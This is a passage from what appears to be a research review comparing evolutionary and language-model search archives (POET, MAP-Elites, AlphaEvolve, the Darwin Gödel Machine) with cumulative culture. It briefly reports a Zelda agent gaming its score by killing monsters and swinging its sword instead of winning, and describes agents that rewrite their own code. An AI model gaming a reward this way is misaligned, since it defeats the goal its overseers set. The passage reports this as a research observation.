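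The minimal criterion also had to change. A level is too easy if a player that moves at random can win it, and too hard if a tree-search program can't win it when given 40 milliseconds to simulate possible moves before each action.

PINSKY admits only levels that another program has already beaten, so the claim to solve unsolvable problems is narrower than it sounds. PINSKY's contribution is to train neural networks to play levels that they can't learn directly. Checking levels this way also requires a fast simulator, which a real-world task may not have.

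The first experiments used one run for each game. The last column gives the share of tests in which an agent from another level replaced a level's current agent, which is how the POET researchers counted transfers. The calculation assumes a full set of 30 levels in every round.

| Game | Playable levels | Levels solved | Transfers | Share of tests that led to a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zelda*, one door | 684 | 443 | 3,705 | 51% |
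| *Zelda*, several doors | 1,353 | 173 | 8,560 | 57% |
| Solarfox | 448 | 380 | 730 | 7% |

The game with the most transfers had by far the lowest share of solved levels, and the game with the fewest transfers had the highest share. One reason is the *Zelda* scoring, which gave a point for each monster killed as well as for the key and the door. An agent could earn more by killing monsters than by winning, and one agent picked up the key, killed a monster and then swung its sword for the rest of the game. An agent that killed two monsters could replace an agent that had killed only one, although it was no closer to winning.

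When Dharna and colleagues changed the score to reward winning quickly, two new runs with one door solved 90% and 83% of the playable levels, up from about 65%. With several doors, the share solved rose from 13% to 29%.

The PINSKY experiments also tested whether direct training could solve levels from late in a run. Direct training failed on the *Zelda* levels but succeeded on the supposedly hard *Solarfox* ones. A three-stage curriculum taken from PINSKY's solved levels worked for *Solarfox*. For *Zelda*, it failed at the last stage in one case and after the first stage in the others.

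Dharna and colleagues take this as confirmation that transfer is necessary, but each test used only one randomly chosen level per stage, so the failures could also come from a poor choice of levels. The Solarfox result fits the evidence on deception, since POET adds little where an ordinary optimizer can reach the solution by itself.

In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at how agents moved between levels in eight runs. After each run, they sorted the levels into "species" by six features: the numbers of doors, monsters, inner walls and keys, and the lengths of the shortest paths from the player to the key and from the key to the door or doors.

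Most transfers happened between levels of the same species (66% in one run with several doors). Transfers between species were rarer, but Dharna and colleagues call them crucial. They report that, in the six runs with a minimal criterion, 39% to 75% of the solved levels "required" a transfer from another species.

The evidence doesn't support "required". No run had transfer switched off, so the figures show only that such transfers took place on levels that the system later solved. The paper's text also defines the figures as the share of solved levels that had received an agent from another species, while the table caption defines them as the chance that a level was solved once it had received one. The first definition is much more plausible. In the run with the 75% figure, PINSKY solved only 13% of the levels, which would be hard to explain if a transfer between species usually led to success.

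The species are also rough groupings. The six features leave out the monsters' positions, so two levels can have identical features even if only one starts the player next to a monster. Some transfers within a species may therefore have been between levels of very different difficulty.

In one case, PINSKY copied a level and moved its monster into the shortest path between the player and the key. The agent on the new level never solved it, but what it learned there made it better at the original level. When it replaced the agent on the original level, PINSKY solved that level for the first time. This resembles the walker that learned to stand among stumps, except that here the harder problem remained unsolved. Dharna and colleagues compare transfer to exaptation, since a behaviour that developed for one challenge turns out to be useful for another.

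They also removed the minimal criterion in two runs, one with a single door and one with several. Most of the levels then belonged to one species, and most transfers stayed within it. The share of solved levels fell from 83–90% to 61% with one door, and from 29% to 10% with several. Some of that fall may reflect impossible levels, which the tree-search program would have excluded. Impossible levels don't explain the loss of variety as easily, which suggests that the criterion, besides blocking bad levels, helped keep different kinds of level in the pool. This result is tentative because there was only one run for each version of the game.

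## Archives that grow by language-model proposals

POET's mutations are random, and most are useless. A language model can propose the changes instead. The search gives the model a stored program and its score, and prompts it to write a better one. Because the model was trained on a huge amount of human-written code, it can replace a slow routine with a faster one in a single edit, which random changes would almost never do.

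According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Evolution through Large Models (Lehman et al.) was an early system of this kind and used models trained on code as mutation operators.

Language models can also read stored solutions for ideas, whereas the earlier searches used them only as parents or as reference points for measuring novelty. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that combining two programs line by line usually breaks them. Its system instead shows the model one parent program and several other stored programs, called inspirations, and the model works their ideas into the parent. A stored program can therefore influence later ones without becoming their ancestor, and a family tree that records only parents misses that influence.

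### Asking a model what is interesting

Using a language model can avoid the problem of choosing a descriptor, because the model can compare a new candidate with the stored ones and judge in words whether the difference matters.

OMNI (Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2024) uses a language model to help choose tasks for a learning agent. A system that looks only for tasks on which the agent is making progress can get stuck on endless dull variations, such as collecting two stones and then three. OMNI also asks the model which tasks would be interestingly new, given what the agent can already do. It did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. That comparison tests the model's judgement but doesn't test whether an archive helps.

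OMNI-EPIC, by Maxence Faldor and colleagues, goes further by having the model write the tasks. The model reads related tasks from an archive, proposes a new one in words and then writes the program for it, including the simulated world and the reward. Another check rejects tasks that are too similar to stored ones. The archive also keeps tasks that the agent failed to learn, so the model can propose something easier. OMNI-EPIC can write any task that its simulator can run, whereas Enhanced POET could draw any shape of ground but always set the task of walking across it.

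Quality-diversity through AI feedback, by Herbie Bradley and colleagues, applies the same idea to creative writing. It keeps a MAP-Elites grid of texts, in which one niche might hold horror stories with happy endings. A language model generates new texts from stored ones, and a model also scores their quality and assigns them to niches. The method filled more of the grid with high-scoring texts than controls without a quality-diversity archive did, and human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's scores.

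These systems rely on the model's judgment instead of a descriptor chosen by the designer. That judgment can favor a narrow range of results, as it did when Earle and colleagues used a model in place of Picbreeder's users.

### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system for problems whose solutions a computer can score. The user supplies a scoring program, a starting program with the editable parts marked, and any useful background. The starting program can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number.

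In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and some inspirations from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program, and adds it to the database with its results if it is promising. The system can run easy tests first to waste less computing on bad programs.

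DeepMind has not released the code, so outsiders know the database mostly from descriptions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, top-ranked programs return to it. The ranking balances score against variety in features such as program length, using MAP-Elites or "islands", which are populations that evolve separately. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the database ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when full. It is therefore a selective pool of parents and can lose stepping stones.

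For example, CodeEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, keeps a separate MAP-Elites archive on each island and sometimes copies an island's better programs to neighbouring islands. When refining a solution, it picks a parent with probability inversely proportional to the program's rank, so the best program is ten times as likely to be picked as the tenth best. When exploring, it picks a parent at random, and it explores more often if progress stalls.

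### What AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One of the new records was for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch another of the same size at once.

The system also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first improvement in this setting on Strassen's 1969 method. At Google, AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling of work in data centres, simplified a circuit for a hardware accelerator and sped up a step in training the models it uses.

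These results show that the whole system works, but not that its archive is responsible. Novikov and colleagues compared the system with a version that ignored the database and gave the model the same initial program every time. That version did worse on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, so building on earlier programs helped. But a search that only kept improving its single best program might also have beaten it.

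AlphaEvolve performed better with better language models. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved only 10 to 20 lines of code at a time and needed millions of model outputs, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The archive is only one of several differences between these systems and the older kind of search.

### Searching without the archive

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much the machinery of code evolution adds. Their first baseline asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best one, without an archive. The second generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. Each new batch draws only on the one before it.

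They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem. The version without an archive matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the version with a one-batch memory did so on six. The version with memory also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a smaller budget.

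Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems that call for good approximate solutions. In ten machine-learning competitions, the one-batch version beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six, and independent sampling beat it in two. Seeing earlier attempts seems to help in some domains, but a short memory may be enough.

These are small samples. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run for each mathematical problem, and a longer search might benefit more from an archive. However, they cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

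The kissing number is the main exception. AlphaEvolve's construction has 593 spheres, while both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues note that on this problem models tend to build an arrangement from scratch rather than extend a known one, so repeated improvement probably matters more. But an archive was not enough by itself, since ShinkaEvolve has one and did worst.

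Assumpção and colleagues reach a different conclusion about CodeEvolve. It beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems under matched conditions, and they report that no single component was enough alone. The archive is therefore part of a useful combination, but these results don't establish how much of the gain is due to it. Beating ShinkaEvolve is also less impressive if independent sampling can often do the same.

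### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a user's problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of search to the program that makes the edits. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark.

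The agent is a language model plus the code that tells it how to work and gives it tools. The model never changes. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each step, a separate model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests a general improvement. The agent writes that improvement into its own code, creating a new agent.

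Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive permanently, even if it scores lower than its parent. This is a minimal criterion. Zhang and colleagues describe the archive as a collection of interestingly different agents, but the algorithm doesn't measure whether an agent is different, and variety comes from the rule for choosing parents.

The rule gives agent *i* a weight *wᵢ* that depends on its benchmark score *αᵢ*, between 0 and 1, and on *nᵢ*, the number of its offspring that can still edit code:

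wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

The first factor rises with the score and the second falls with each working offspring. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose the archive holds two agents. One scores 0.5 and has four working offspring, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The other scores 0.2 and has no working offspring, so its weight is about 0.047. The stronger agent has a 68% chance of being selected. Once it has nine working offspring, that chance falls to about 51%. A weak agent can therefore become a parent long after it joined the archive, whereas POET discards its older agents.

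### Scores and ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, it rose from 14% to 38%.

The best agent solved 30.7% of the full Polyglot benchmark, up from 14.2% for the first agent. The drop from its 38% score on the search's own 50 tasks suggests that the search had partly selected for good results on those tasks, which is another case of the lucky-elite problem.

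Zhang and colleagues tested which parts mattered by changing one at a time. One version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. Another kept the archive but used the original agent to make every change, so improvements in the agents could not make them better at modifying code. A third, "greedy" version always chose the best agent in the archive as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
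|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive cut the gain from 30 points to 3 on SWE-bench and from 24 points to none on Polyglot. But the version without the archive is a weak control, because it has to build on its latest agent even after a bad edit, when any programmer would go back to the last good version.

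The greedy version, which can return to the best agent so far, achieved about two thirds of the full gain on each benchmark, so most of the archive's benefit seems to come from that ability. The remaining third is the better estimate of what weaker agents add as stepping stones.

Even that third is uncertain. If an agent gets a lucky score, the greedy version keeps choosing it as the parent, so part of the shortfall may come from noisy tests. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so they don't show how much the controls vary. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

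The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors include two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that kept only improvements would have rejected both, though it might have found another route. Also, a small drop on a noisy test may not be a real loss of ability.

Self-modification contributed less to the system's gains than its name suggests. When the original agent made every change, the system still achieved 63% of the full system's gain on SWE-bench and 58% on Polyglot. However, about 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with about 33% in the versions without an archive or without self-modification.

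### Successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* lists Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems that also let agents edit their own self-modification procedure. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine and has agents share experience.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys many more, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform because an agent's own score is a poor guide to the quality of its offspring. This rule is closer to the idea of a stepping stone than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It also differs from favouring long lineages, which didn't help in *From Admission to Retention*, because a long lineage isn't necessarily successful.

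Comparing final scores with and without an archive doesn't show what happens during a run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. Each run had 100 iterations.

The best program was typically six steps from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks. Most attempts led to no improvement. Picbreeder's skull took 74 generations, but the numbers are hard to compare because a language model can change far more in one step than a random mutation can, and the step counts include parents but not inspirations.

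In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines that the same lineage had already deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The cultural ratchet preserves improvements, but these searches keep bringing back lines they have discarded. Not every repeat is wasteful, since a deleted line may be worth restoring after other parts of the program change. Pelleriti and colleagues still suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted.

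### Accumulation or recall

A new program in one of these archives inherits from stored programs and also draws on what the language model learned from human writing. A higher score can therefore come from the model's recall, with the archive adding little. An older search that mutated networks at random could not draw on human writing in this way.

The model can't have recalled complete answers where AlphaEvolve's constructions beat every published one, though it could have recalled some of the 75% that only matched the best known results. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the Gemini 2.5 models they used had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, months before DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, so those models couldn't have memorised AlphaEvolve's new records either.

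It is harder to rule out that the model recalled a method. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve its usual prompt for packing circles into a square, which includes expert hints about layouts and software, it reached the best earlier result in all three runs. With a plainer prompt, it did so in one of three. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that adds research from outside the model. The system improved the starting algorithms on all nine of its benchmarks, and ablations and case studies indicated that the research guided its designs. In both cases, part of the apparent discovery came from knowledge that people had already written down.

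The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements also resemble earlier human work. It learned to edit files by replacing a passage, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, as agents built by human engineers already did. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench is probably in the models' training data, which is one reason they included the less common Polyglot benchmark.

But recall alone can't explain the gain, because the model was the same throughout the run. The later agents did better because their code had changed, and the changes often helped on other benchmarks and with other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent 19%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred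 less well. With two other models, it beat the starting agent by only 1.2 and 1.3 points, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the gains generalise across models.

So the archive can accumulate working code even when every idea in it is old. Independent sampling is the most direct test of whether a score depended on that accumulation, because each program comes only from the prompt and the model. It succeeded on four of nine problems, which suggests that ShinkaEvolve's archive did not improve the final score on those four.

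In a further test, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but typically achieved 76% of its score. This shows that much of the gain came from the prompt and the model, and that the original program was one of many they could have produced. The prompt included stored programs, so the test doesn't measure the model's recall alone.

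In the other test, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, left their structure alone and gave a standard tuning method 24 trials to adjust the constants. The tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where they made that comparison. In one run on placing points to form large triangles, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 iterations, while tuning a program from that run reached 0.886. The later part of these searches apparently consisted mostly of adjusting numbers, which requires neither an archive nor a language model.

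In their analysis, the most common edits changed constants, but the edits most likely to raise the score added an outside dependency, such as a software library. This result is tentative because few edits did so and the automatic labels for this category were unreliable. If it holds, the most useful single step was often to borrow something people had already made.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares a language-model-guided evolutionary search with a plain genetic algorithm on a family of quantum error-correcting codes, which spread information over many unreliable quantum bits. On a measure of how much information the codes could hold, the genetic algorithm scored 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations, while the language-model search scored 704 with 213,000.

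The language model did better on a measure that also counts protection against errors. Its best code scored 12.0 but splits into smaller codes, and its best code that doesn't split scored 8.0. At two sizes where the language model had failed, the genetic algorithm's codes scored at most 4.0. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the genetic algorithm received no feedback about error protection and the language model received inflated feedback about it. Still, the model's knowledge seems to have led to better kinds of code, while blind mutation raised a simple numerical score much more efficiently.

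Gideoni and colleagues found their largest gain on one problem by reformulating it. The goal was to find the lowest possible bound in a mathematical inequality. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. People had supplied the wider search space, and the baseline without an archive did as well with it as the others.

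## Whether an archive counts as cumulative culture

The searches described so far often reach good solutions by altering earlier ones, much as people improve their tools. Whether these are the same kind of process depends partly on what "cumulative culture" means, which researchers disagree about.

### Two definitions

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed how others had used the term and proposed four core criteria:

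- Change: an individual or group does something new, or modifies an existing behaviour or product.
- Social transmission: others acquire the change by social learning.
- Improvement: the change raises performance on some measure that matters to those who use it.
- Repetition: the sequence recurs, so that improvements build up over time.

The last two exclude many traditions. Fashions in first names spread by social learning, but new names work no better than old ones. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but the habit has not developed further.

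Some animals do meet all four. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, a homing pigeon learned a route and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer, and repeated this over five "generations". The chains ended up with shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that had also flown the journey repeatedly.

In *Mere Recurrence and Cumulative Culture at the Margins*, Buskell and Tennie (2021) drop the requirement that cumulative culture involve improvement. Their minimal definition depends on learners copying know-how and so passing on the form of a trait. Borg and colleagues, including Buskell and Tennie, describe cumulative culture as the modification and retention of socially transmitted traits. A tradition can then be cumulative even if its changes are useless or harmful.

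The minimal definition has a drawback that Buskell and Tennie call the problem of "mere recurrence". A behaviour may keep appearing because each generation copies it or because each generation reinvents it. Steady improvement would suggest that people are building on what they inherited, but the minimal definition does not require improvement.

### Four algorithms against the criteria

Mesoudi and Thornton had animals and people in mind, so applying their criteria to algorithms takes some judgement. The last row of the table covers the minimal definition's requirement that changes persist.

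| Criterion | Novelty search | MAP-Elites | POET | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Yes, by random mutation | Yes, by random mutation | Yes, by mutating courses and by agents' practice | Yes, by a language model's edits |
| Social transmission | No. Offspring inherit from parents in the population, and archived solutions have no offspring | Doubtful. Offspring start from a stored elite, but no learner copies it | Doubtful. Trained agents move between courses, but they replace the residents and don't teach them | Doubtful, but closest. An agent reads and edits the code it inherited |
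| Improvement | Not required. The search selects for difference, and better performance is a by-product | Yes, within each cell, if the scores are accurate | Yes, on each course | Yes, from 20% to 50% of SWE-bench tasks |
| Repetition | Changes accumulate, but improvements need not | Yes, until each reachable cell holds its best solution | Yes, as agents carry skills to new courses | Yes, over 80 iterations |
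| Retention of changes | Only while a lineage survives in the population | Yes, until a better solution takes the cell | Yes in surviving lineages, but POET discards retired agents | Yes. Every agent that still works stays |

Novelty search most clearly fails to count as cumulative culture. It does worst on social transmission, where dropping the improvement requirement doesn't help. The other three meet every criterion except, perhaps, social transmission, so most of the disagreement is about whether a program that copies a stored solution is doing anything like social learning.

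Mesoudi and Thornton's assessment of a baboon experiment suggests that they would not count an archive as cumulative culture. Each baboon had to remember a pattern that the experimenters had derived from the previous baboon's choices. Performance improved along the chain, but Mesoudi and Thornton judge that the baboons had no direct opportunity for social learning. MAP-Elites passes solutions along in a similar way, since one candidate becomes the starting point for another without either observing or learning from the other.

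Language-model systems are harder to exclude from cumulative culture. In CodeEvolve, the model reads several stored programs and works their ideas into another one. Source code shows both a result and how it is produced, so this is closer to copying know-how than anything in MAP-Elites.

Mesoudi and Thornton also list five extended criteria that go beyond steady refinement: traits that depend on earlier traits, a split into several lineages, recombination between lineages, exaptation, and cultural niche construction, in which culture leads to new standards for its own products. Their example of niche construction is the car, which created a demand for better rubber tyres. They found evidence of the core criteria in other species but not of the extended ones, and they suspect that only the extended ones explain why humans have been so successful.

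Some archives meet several of these criteria. POET's walker learned to stand among stumps and then used the skill on flat ground, which is exaptation. POET also creates new courses, each with its own contest between agents, though the scoring formula stays the same. Neither POET nor the Darwin Gödel Machine combines two parents, but CodeEvolve's use of inspirations is similar to doing so.

An algorithm can therefore have features that Mesoudi and Thornton found only in humans and still fail a core criterion that pigeons meet. They present the extended criteria as additions to the core. That ordering works for animals but not for programs that people designed, so an archive can't be placed on a scale that runs from apes to humans.

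### Could one individual have invented it alone?

Another test comes from the zone of latent solutions, which Tennie, Call and Tomasello proposed for apes. A behaviour lies inside a species' zone if an individual with the right materials produces it without ever having seen it. Finding such a behaviour throughout a group is poor evidence of cumulative culture.

Some wild chimpanzees, for instance, use branches to scoop algae out of water. Elisa Bandini and Claudio Tennie reported in 2017 that chimpanzees who had never seen this done began doing it on their own. Tennie, Braun and colleagues (2016) apply this kind of "island test" to early stone tools, asking whether someone alone on an island could have invented them. Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, cite this work as evidence against a major role for copying in the earliest Acheulean handaxes.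 They think later handaxes, from about 800,000 years ago, are more likely to have depended on copying.

Nobody can run the test properly on people because, as Mesoudi and Thornton point out, adults arrive at a laboratory having already absorbed a huge amount of culture, and an experiment lasts hours rather than a lifetime.

A computer scientist can run something close to the island test on an algorithm by starting again from random weights and optimizing directly for the solution. POET's researchers did this with the courses that POET had solved. Both the island test and this control check whether a result depends on inheritance, and both start from a trait that somebody has already found.

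Mesoudi and Thornton prefer to treat this as a matter of degree, measured by how likely a naive individual is to invent the trait or how long the trait takes to learn. Woolley and Stanley's experiment with Picbreeder images gives such a measure, since most runs reached the simple pattern and none reached the skull.

The parallel fails in two places, and the first is the budget of trials. A chimpanzee's lifetime naturally limits what it could invent alone, but an algorithm has no lifetime, and with enough trials it might find almost anything its encoding can represent. A failed control therefore shows only that the solution was not found within a particular budget.

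Researchers have to choose how much computation the controls get, and POET's controls got far less than a full POET run. This imbalance is a problem for the claim that an archive searches more efficiently, though not for the claim that no single person could invent a bow, which compares one person with many generations. Sasaki and Biro's pigeon experiment is a better model for testing efficiency, because its control birds also flew the route repeatedly and differed only in not changing partners.

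The other difference is that the zone of latent solutions belongs to a species, which can't swap its cognitive abilities the way a programmer can swap optimizers. Woolley and Stanley's mutation and selection failed to reproduce the skull, but Kumar and colleagues later drew it with gradient descent and a different network layout. So a failed control shows that one method needed the inheritance, which is a narrower result than showing that a species needed it.

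Language models complicate this again, because a trained model isn't naive. The nearest thing to an island test for these systems is Gideoni and colleagues' baseline without an archive. Its results on the four mathematical problems where it kept up with ShinkaEvolve lie inside the model's zone of latent solutions. But the model has that zone because it was trained on human writing, so, like the adult in the laboratory, it has already learned from other people.

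### Tall and wide traditions

Borg and colleagues distinguish two ways in which culture grows. In a tall tradition, each step depends on the one before, as in the imagined history of the fishing net. A wide repertoire grows by adding traditions that don't depend on one another. For example, chimpanzees fish for termites with grass, reach for distant objects with sticks and scoop algae with branches, and a group could pick up these habits in any order.

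A repertoire of many separate traditions can include some that have begun to be built up. Some chimpanzees prop up the anvil on which they crack nuts, which Borg and colleagues treat as a first step in building up a tradition. They also think that the abilities to maintain many traditions and to build on them can exist separately. Early humans seem to have had many separate traditions before they built any of them up very far.

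The four algorithms differ in the same way:

- Novelty search has a wide archive. The record covers more and more behaviours, but none of its entries builds on another. Any tall tradition is in the population, where networks add structure from generation to generation.
- MAP-Elites is wide by design, because it keeps one solution for each kind. It can also build upwards, and Nordmoen and colleagues showed that the ancestors of its robots came from many different body types. The designer's grid limits the width.
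- POET has the best claim to be tall. Agents trained from scratch could not solve its hardest courses, which suggests that the later skills depended on earlier ones. At any one time, though, it is fairly narrow, because its pool of active pairs is small.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps many branches and builds some of them up. With only 80 iterations in each run, none of the branches can be very tall.

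Goal switching in an archive may also be easier than switching between traditions is for a human group. For people, switching becomes harder as the traditions grow. In MAP-Elites, all the solutions share one encoding, so they never become as different from one another as a net and a spear-thrower.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that an archive has no learners. When people adopt a tool, someone watches, tries to reproduce what they saw and may get it wrong, whereas MAP-Elites simply copies a list of numbers. Even POET's transfer is closer to replacement than to teaching, because an agent from another course takes over and the previous agent is discarded.

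Exact copying also makes it harder to count an archive as cumulative culture. In Joseph Henrich's model, which Mesoudi and Thornton call the most influential in the field, newcomers try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Their copying is unreliable, and progress depends on occasional lucky guesses or errors. An archive copies exactly, so it avoids the losses that unreliable copying causes in human groups.

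An archive is also a single central store, while knowledge in a human group is spread over many people who each know part of it. A designer usually writes the fitness function that decides what the archive keeps, whereas people argue about what counts as a good tool and change their minds. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated society of language-model agents, criticizes POET on this point because POET generates its own courses but still optimizes a fixed objective, completing the task.

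Together, these features make an archive look more like genetic evolution than culture. Borg and colleagues name three differences between the two. Genes come from one or two parents, pass almost entirely from parent to child, and generally change between generations. A cultural trait can have any number of sources, can also pass between peers, and can change during a person's life.

The basic form of MAP-Elites resembles genetic inheritance in each respect. Each solution has one parent, which passes on its numbers once, and the change happens during copying. This is a serious problem for the analogy, since Mesoudi and Thornton's account of cumulative culture explicitly excludes improvement through genetic mutation and inheritance.

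POET fits the comparison with genes less neatly, because its agents change through practice, pass on what they have learned and move to courses other than their own. CodeEvolve draws on several sources at once. The comparison is therefore strongest for the simplest archives and weakens as systems add learning and reading.

The usual reply is that evolution doesn't depend on its material, an idea Borg and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They also argue that cultural inheritance doesn't require strict copying and that high fidelity itself evolved gradually, so a system that starts with perfect copies isn't disqualified.

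This reply establishes that an archive can evolve, but genes also evolve, so evolving alone doesn't make an archive cultural. The reply also doesn't address the archive's lack of learners.

Culture also may not have to consist of learners watching a teacher. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that researchers have overstated the role of copying, especially from a single model, and that culture lacks clear lines of parents and offspring. If he is right, an archive's clear family trees are another way it differs from culture. Moore and Tennie reply that copying is easy to overlook, since a fan can learn a chant from a whole crowd and learners may copy different parts of a skill from different people. They conclude that cultural lineages may be more common than Sterelny thinks, but grant that how much copying went into particular skills is an empirical question.

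A better reply is that much of human culture is stored in objects. Borg and colleagues say that information is what reproduces, and that a behaviour, an artefact or a written account can carry it. A library keeps knowledge after its authors have died, though the library itself doesn't learn. On this view, an archive resembles the library and not the whole society, so the comparison holds only if something interprets what the archive stores. Random mutation changes a program without interpreting it, whereas a language model at least takes in the program's text and responds to it.

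In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested how much understanding human improvement needs, which bears on the objection that a language model or mutation operator doesn't understand what it is improving. People adjusted four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five. Each person had a few attempts and received the settings and speeds of the previous person's last two wheels.

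The wheels got faster along the chains, but people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start. Derex and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants to predict which of two wheels would be faster. In some chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. The theories didn't noticeably speed up the wheels, and they seem to have narrowed the range of designs the next person tried.

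*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such work, concludes more broadly that selective copying of successful solutions is enough. A lack of understanding therefore doesn't disqualify an archive. But the wheel experiment doesn't answer the objection about learners, because its participants still looked at someone else's wheel and decided what to do with it. It also concerns a single device with a fixed measure of speed. Derex argues in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* that such refinement differs from accumulation that exploits new natural phenomena, and that only the second kind accounts for the unmatched diversity and complexity of human culture.

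### People editing a public archive

Between 1998 and 2012, the software company MathWorks ran 19 online programming contests that were set up much like a search with an archive. Each lasted about a week and posed a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time. When someone submitted a program, the organisers scored it and published its code, score and author's username. Anyone could then copy the program, change it and submit the result.

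*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed all 47,967 contest entries. On average, the best program in a contest scored 40 times better than the first. Only about 6% of entries beat the leader at the time.

Every entry except the first copied at least one line from an earlier one, and at least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the leader at the time.

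The contests also allow a check for recurrence, in which good programmers facing the same problem write similar code without copying. From 2004 onwards, the contests began with a stage in which people could see only their own entries, and the entries from that stage mostly had little in common. Entries from separate contests shared 8 lines on average, compared with 200 for entries in the same contest. The resemblance within a contest must have come largely from the public store.

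Miu and colleagues divided the entries into "tweaks", which changed the leading program slightly, and "leaps", which differed greatly from it. Among entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1. A successful leap gained about eleven times as much on average as a successful tweak, which implies that tweaks accounted for a little over half of the progress. Most leaps failed, some of them badly.

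Each entry borrowed directly from about three earlier programs, but its lines traced back to 49 original sources on average. A programmer who copied only the leader therefore inherited the work of many people, much as a descendant in MAP-Elites inherits changes from ancestors in many cells.

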